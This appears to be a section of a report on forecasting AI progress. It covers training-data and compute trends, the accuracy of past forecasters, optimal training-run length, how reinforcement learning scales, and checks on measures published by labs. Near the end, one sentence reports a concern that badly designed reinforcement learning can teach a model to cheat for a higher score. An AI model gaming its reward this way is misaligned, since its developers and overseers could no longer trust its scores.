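The 2022 paper was right about demand. The rule of six operations per parameter per token lets us recover the size of a dataset from Epoch AI's compute figures:

Llama 3-8B (April 2024): 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) = 15 trillion tokens

Llama 4 Scout (April 2025): 4.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 17 × 10⁹) = 40 trillion tokens

Datasets therefore passed the predicted limit of 10 trillion tokens well before 2026, and Scout's was four times that size, though it also included images and video. The 2022 forecast was largely right about the growth of datasets, but training didn't stall, because the limit had been calculated as if the prevailing idea of good training text wouldn't change.

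The 2024 forecast isn't due yet, but it still looks plausible, because two estimates of when a training dataset will reach 300 trillion tokens both fall within its range. If developers expand model and dataset equally, datasets grow with the square root of compute, so compute growth of 5× a year means dataset growth of about 2.2× a year. Going from 40 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would then take two and a half years, until late 2027. The second estimate starts from Astra. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 29 times the compute estimated for Astra, or about two years of growth at 5× a year, which gives a date of late 2028.

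Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". But Epoch AI thinks text is unlikely to limit scaling before 2030, partly because developers are getting better at training on AI-generated text. It expects power and chip manufacturing to be tighter constraints. Its report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also found the likely bottlenecks surmountable, according to Epoch AI's account of its work in 2025.

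So far, the record fits Epoch AI's view better, because capability scores have risen faster since late 2024. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish dataset sizes for their main models. If one of these companies used up the public text in 2027, outsiders might see only that it was using more synthetic data, which could have other causes.

### What people expected AI to do

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters through the company Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*.

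| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about three benchmarks and too optimistic about the one that measured robustness. Two of the four results fell outside their 90% intervals. They greatly underestimated progress on MATH. They had expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, but Google's Minerva came within two points of that three years earlier. Steinhardt's own expectations had been even lower.

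The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the following summer. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts to forecast risks to humanity, along with many shorter-term questions that would show how accurate they were. The institute scored the shorter-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). For AI, it calculated the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred.

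| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for this had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. The superforecasters had given the event a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were therefore 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, so both groups did badly. The log score separates them more clearly because the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

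These four failures are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have gotten all four questions wrong. The participants overestimated progress on some climate technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. It also found that accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to how much existential risk people predicted, so we can't use these results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

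Errors have been less one-sided since then. In an AI Digest survey from around the start of 2025, participants slightly overestimated AI's performance on some benchmarks by the end of the year, including one for software repair. They greatly underestimated revenue, predicting a combined annual total of roughly $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the result was about $30 billion. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, although Todd's review found that most forecasters were still expecting too little.

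### Would a straight line have done better?

Extrapolation would not have made the MATH forecast accurate. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They extended the trend in model size and found that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, far more than anyone could build. A year later, Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion. The trend did not account for Minerva's training on a large collection of mathematical text or its use of step-by-step working.

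Trends in average scores are more reliable. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard tasks but 18 points for a single task. This supports forecasting with a combined measure such as the ECI, though even the ECI's trend line missed the speed-up that came with reasoning models.

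Forecasts of METR's time horizon depend heavily on which past period the analyst extrapolates. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. If it had doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, it would have reached only 7 hours. The AI Futures Project gave more weight to recent data, and its median assumption of a 4.5-month doubling time would have given about 22 hours. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the AI Futures Project's assumption was closer than the long-run trend.

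Spending has been easier to predict than capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 also seems to have been right. Companies announce data centers years ahead and take a long time to build them, so analysts already know much about next year's spending, but new training methods can arrive without warning.

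To forecast capability, a sensible forecaster would start from the recent trend in a broad measure and then widen the range, mainly upward. Most people in the 2021 and 2022 exercises seem to have expected progress closer to the slower pace of earlier years. But upward adjustment isn't always right, because results on the robustness benchmark and the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP were both lower than forecast.

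### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

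Metaculus bases these points on the log score. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between two forecasters is:

100 × ln(probability one gave to the actual outcome ÷ probability the other gave)

A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, because e^0.20 is 1.22. A lead of 0.26 points means they gave it about a quarter of one percent more. If the bots gave the right answer 60%, the professionals would have given it about 73% under the old 20-point gap and 60.2% under the new 0.26-point gap.

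A tie doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, since luck in which events occurred could hide a modest difference. The contest also used questions that could be settled within months, so it doesn't show whether bots would have foreseen reasoning models, or whether they are any better than people at forecasting AI several years ahead. Bots could still be useful to analysts, because they can answer thousands of short-range questions about AI at little cost and build a track record much faster than a human panel can.

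## What an analyst without lab access can add

An outsider can use public numbers, arithmetic and patience to improve on published work. titotal found errors in the *AI 2027* forecast by running its code, and another group rebuilt the ECI with four kinds of ability instead of one. Some useful contributions need even less. Epoch AI used a few published growth rates to work out how long a training run should last, and Toby Ord used charts from OpenAI's product launches to estimate how well reinforcement learning scales.

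### How long should a training run last?

Training for longer gets more compute out of the same chips. But in 2022 Epoch AI pointed out that a developer who starts early has to use the chips and methods available then, while a rival who starts later and finishes on the same day can use better ones.

Suppose that the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year, and that a developer has to finish by time T. If it buys its chips and starts at time S, each dollar gives it this much compute:

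F(S) = H × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

H is the compute that a dollar's worth of chips performs per year at time zero. Starting later improves the chips but leaves less time to use them. To find the best starting time, we take the derivative:

dF/dS = H × e^(g × S) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1 ÷ g, so the best run lasts 1 ÷ g years. If a run is longer than that, the developer would have got more compute by starting later.

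Better algorithms and growing budgets also reward waiting. Their growth factors multiply, so their continuous rates add up:

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 42.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.28 + 0.54 = 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 0.28 + 1.04 = 1.32 | 9.1 months |
| All three | 0.28 + 0.54 + 1.04 = 1.86 | 6.4 months |

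Epoch AI published 2.5 months for the last case, a figure that doesn't follow from its own rates. It corrected the figure for chips and budgets soon after publication, and presumably forgot to update the one that also includes algorithms. The mistake mattered because Epoch AI concluded that runs would probably last less than three months if developers couldn't add chips during a run.

If developers can add chips during a run, they have no reason to wait for a bigger budget, because money that arrives later can still buy chips for the same run. In that case, the limit is 14.6 months.

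### Testing the limit on real runs

A group of Harvard students tested the model in a post on the forum LessWrong, with an Epoch AI researcher as their mentor. They started with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mainly because developers hadn't reported how long the others took. The longest of those 95 lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest limit they tested, 5.4 months, but none of the others. They got the 5.4-month limit by using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress.

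The students were more than 95% confident that developers don't choose run lengths the way the model assumes. The average run used chips that had been out for two and a half years, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. A developer timing its start to get better chips would have used new ones. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the students that they didn't plan around future hardware.

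Another of their tests is less convincing. They found that longer runs got more compute per dollar, which suggested that developers could have gained by training for longer. But they charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, even though the chips go on to do other work, so doubling a run's length automatically halved its cost per operation.

Jaime Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still defended the model as an upper limit. That seems right, since a company that trains for three years will fall behind its rivals even if no one has done the calculation.

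Epoch AI later updated the limit and compared it with 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release. With algorithms improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, the limit is:

12 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 12 ÷ 1.40 = 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the limit on training time is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time had grown 1.4× a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't add chips any faster, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

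Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. On this trend, a frontier run would last about seven months by September 2026. But GPT-4.5's run probably took three to five and a half months, and GPT-6 Astra's would have taken about three and a half months if it used 100,000 GPUs at 40% utilization. Two runs from one company are weak evidence, but faster algorithmic progress would give developers a reason to keep runs short. If all training methods together improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the limit on run length is only 4.6 months.

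### Measuring the slope of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it showed two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer each question (inference). Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a factor of 100.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from increasing inference compute with those from increasing reinforcement learning compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute to achieve the same improvement. Matching a 100-fold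 increase in inference compute therefore takes about a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in reinforcement learning compute.

That figure is approximate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the details. OpenAI later published a chart on which the score rose from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. We can fit either a straight line or an S-shaped curve to each chart:

| Chart | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
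|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o1 and o3 | 7,400× | 4,500× |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because companies used so little of it. In Ord's example, increasing it from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that the leading companies were close to that point, and that another tenfold or hundredfold increase would be the last cheap one.

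In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, Ord gives a possible reason for the poor scaling. In pre-training, each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once it can predict most text well. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. But these are upper limits, and one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web page. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more information.

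The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is narrow, because it comes from one company and one type of test. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, which his rule predicts if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. But OpenAI hasn't said how much GPT-5 had, so this is not an independent test. The comparison also treats reinforcement learning and inference as alternatives, but a model needs reinforcement learning to make good use of long reasoning. Better training methods could also make the slope steeper.

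Ord concluded more broadly that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, partly because scaling up pre-training had stalled. New data from OpenAI contradicts the claim about pre-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that before any reinforcement learning, OpenAI's newer models predict text much better than its older ones. This evidence doesn't show whether Ord's slope still holds, because it concerns a different stage of training.

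### A small project on Epoch AI's data

Anyone with a laptop can do a project of this kind. Epoch AI updates its database daily and makes it free to use with attribution. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives a few lines of Python that load the whole file. We can use it to estimate how fast the training compute of the largest language models has grown since 2020 and forecast how large the largest run will be by the end of 2027.

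A sensible first check is to compare two well-known models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026, 6.27 years later:

(9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 × 10²³)^(1 ÷ 6.27) = 3,133^(1 ÷ 6.27) = 3.6× a year

Epoch AI's published rate is 5×. At that rate, Astra would have needed about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times its estimate. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

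- GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so the comparison starts from a high point.
- The published rate describes the top five models, not just the largest. For all notable models since 2010, Our World in Data gives 4.3× a year.
- Growth may have slowed. Astra used only 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier.
- A company may have trained something larger without disclosing enough for an estimate.
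- Astra's estimate may be too low. But even if the true figure were three times as high, growth would be only 4.3× a year, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The next step is to choose the models. A good filter would keep language models from 2020 onward that were among the five largest at release, drop those whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, and keep only one version of each base model. We should write these rules down before fitting anything, because it is tempting to adjust them until the answer looks right.

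To show the remaining steps by hand, we can use eight well-known large models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
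| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

An ordinary regression of log₁₀ compute on release date gives a slope of 0.608 OOM a year, or 4.1× a year. The usual formula gives a 90% interval of 3.4× to 4.8×. With the full dataset, bootstrapping gives a better interval. The computer draws a new sample of the same size at random from the models in the original, allowing duplicates, and fits a line to it. It repeats this a thousand times or more and takes the range of the middle 90% of slopes.

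The interval doesn't include the published 5×, but it also doesn't account for our choice of models. Changing that choice has a large effect:

| Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1× |
| Leave out GPT-3 | 4.0× |
| Leave out Astra | 4.5× |
| Leave out both | 5.0× |
| Use Epoch AI's older, lower figure for GPT-4.5 | 3.8× |

The first and last models therefore account for the whole difference from the published rate. Growth has slowed if the next few very large runs also fall below the old trend line, but if they return to it, Astra was a single low point.

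A forecast should specify the source that will settle it. We could settle ours by the highest estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database on 31 December 2027. The fitted line gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for that date, which looks too high because Astra's training compute was already less than half the line's value. If compute instead grows 3× a year from Astra's level, it will reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

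We can check that against known data centers. The 440,000 Blackwell chips that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 last summer could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in three and a half months at 40% utilization, or about 10²⁸ in 8.6 months, the longest run that makes economic sense. A reasonable forecast therefore has a median of 4 × 10²⁷ and a 90% range from 9.4 × 10²⁶, which would mean no new record, to 1.5 × 10²⁸. We should save a dated copy of the file, since Epoch AI sometimes revises old estimates.

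### What outsiders still can't see

Public data covers released models, but companies have better models that they haven't released. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three models it had used only internally, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, still Anthropic's strongest public model in early December, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the ECI. An internal model from September scored 181.8, and one from November scored 186.3.

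Someone following only Anthropic's public releases was therefore at least two months behind. *AI 2027* had assumed a typical lead of 1.2 months, with a range from about a week to six months. A lead of two or three months is well within that range, but the lead could be longer at other companies.

Without published compute figures, analysts can also make mistakes that are hard to anticipate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were below 10²⁶ FLOP, California's legal threshold, many of them far below, including some that advanced the frontier. An analyst could naturally have assumed that Anthropic's best models were above the threshold. Companies could prevent this mistake by publishing the figures, as Our World in Data has called on them to do. Totals for final runs would still leave out the experiments that take up most of a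 company's research compute.

AI's effect on a company's own research is even harder to measure. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, though METR could at least list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

Outsiders can still examine the reasoning. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once we count the extra compute that Anthropic would want for testing its researchers' additional ideas. One version of the model is:

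software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If compute also doubles, the rate of progress doubles. It would be wrong to credit AI with the whole increase, because much of it wouldn't have happened without the extra chips. Anthropic's total computing bill has risen steeply, which supports Tadepalli's argument, but its accounts don't show how much of that spending went to research.

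The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). In public ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same one-time change arriving later. In that case, its rate should now stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep rising if AI is increasingly speeding up the research. Another year of public scores would help distinguish between these explanations.

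A third reader, dprkay (2026), asked Claude to redraw METR's chart with different sets of models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the public scores, and they don't have the redacted evidence.

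### Checking the measures that companies publish

AI companies began to publish more about their progress in late 2026, partly because some of their leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also said it planned to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff.

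The figure that attracted the most attention was the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In this scheme, AI "leads" when it makes the more important decisions instead of collaborating with a person (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

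The 26% figure is hard to convert into a change in the speed of research. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that measures of this kind ignore how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose that people complete 100 tasks, and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share is 35 ÷ 135 = 26%, though people are doing as much as before. If the extra tasks are unimportant, research has hardly sped up.

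The compute measure is easier to check because outsiders can compare a company's total with their own estimates based on chips, power and spending. They need inside access to check how the company divides that total.

In November OpenAI published a more technical measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower loss means a lower perplexity. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the data and calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

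Two days later, outside analysts Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information could explain most of the change. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Some of the sudden drop would then be delayed progress. We can get a rough idea of how much this matters by averaging over the whole period. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or by 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times the earlier rate, which is still fast but far from seven times.

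Anthropic responded in December with its own loss data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. The published numbers support him on this. They appear below as 机器之心 reports them, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

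| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Each step between the three Claude models added almost five points, but the second step lowered the loss more than five times as much as the first. We can't compare the two companies' losses because they measured them on different text. OpenAI used its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat its test.

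They can, however, test the idea on models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and fitted:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Models improved by 6.9 points a year without any improvement in loss (the value of c). Leading open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit.

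Ord had warned that OpenAI's results might be misleading because newer models train on more code. Ivanov also checked this, and got nearly the same answer when he measured loss on web pages or a mixture of other texts. The result also bears on Ord's own forecast, since progress after pre-training hadn't run out by July 2026. But the data doesn't show how much compute that progress took.

Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. A real limit would also probably lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so more than half of the progress might continue. Kaplan worries about this shift because badly designed reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a higher score.

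Companies could also raise the loss artificially. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but could otherwise be as capable as any other.

### Who pays for outside analysis

Outside analysts often depend on AI companies for money or access. In the most serious case, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to its problems. A company with that access could train its models on the problems or on similar ones, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this because the problems are private.

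Epoch AI has admitted its mistake over disclosure and now lists its funders. Readers can use the list to decide how far to trust a result, but a test is still compromised if one of the competitors has seen it.

Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, an index that ranks Google's models against its rivals'. This is less worrying because the formula and most of the scores are public. Anyone who suspects that the choice of benchmarks favours Google can remove some, refit the index and see whether Gemini's position changes.

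Funding can also influence which questions analysts study, and this is harder to check. The optimistic report on scaling to 2030 that Google DeepMind commissioned may well be correct, but an AI company has less reason to pay for a study of how often its internal tools fail. Unpaid analysts such as Ord and Ivanov have filled some of these gaps, although they usually have to wait for a company to publish something they can use.
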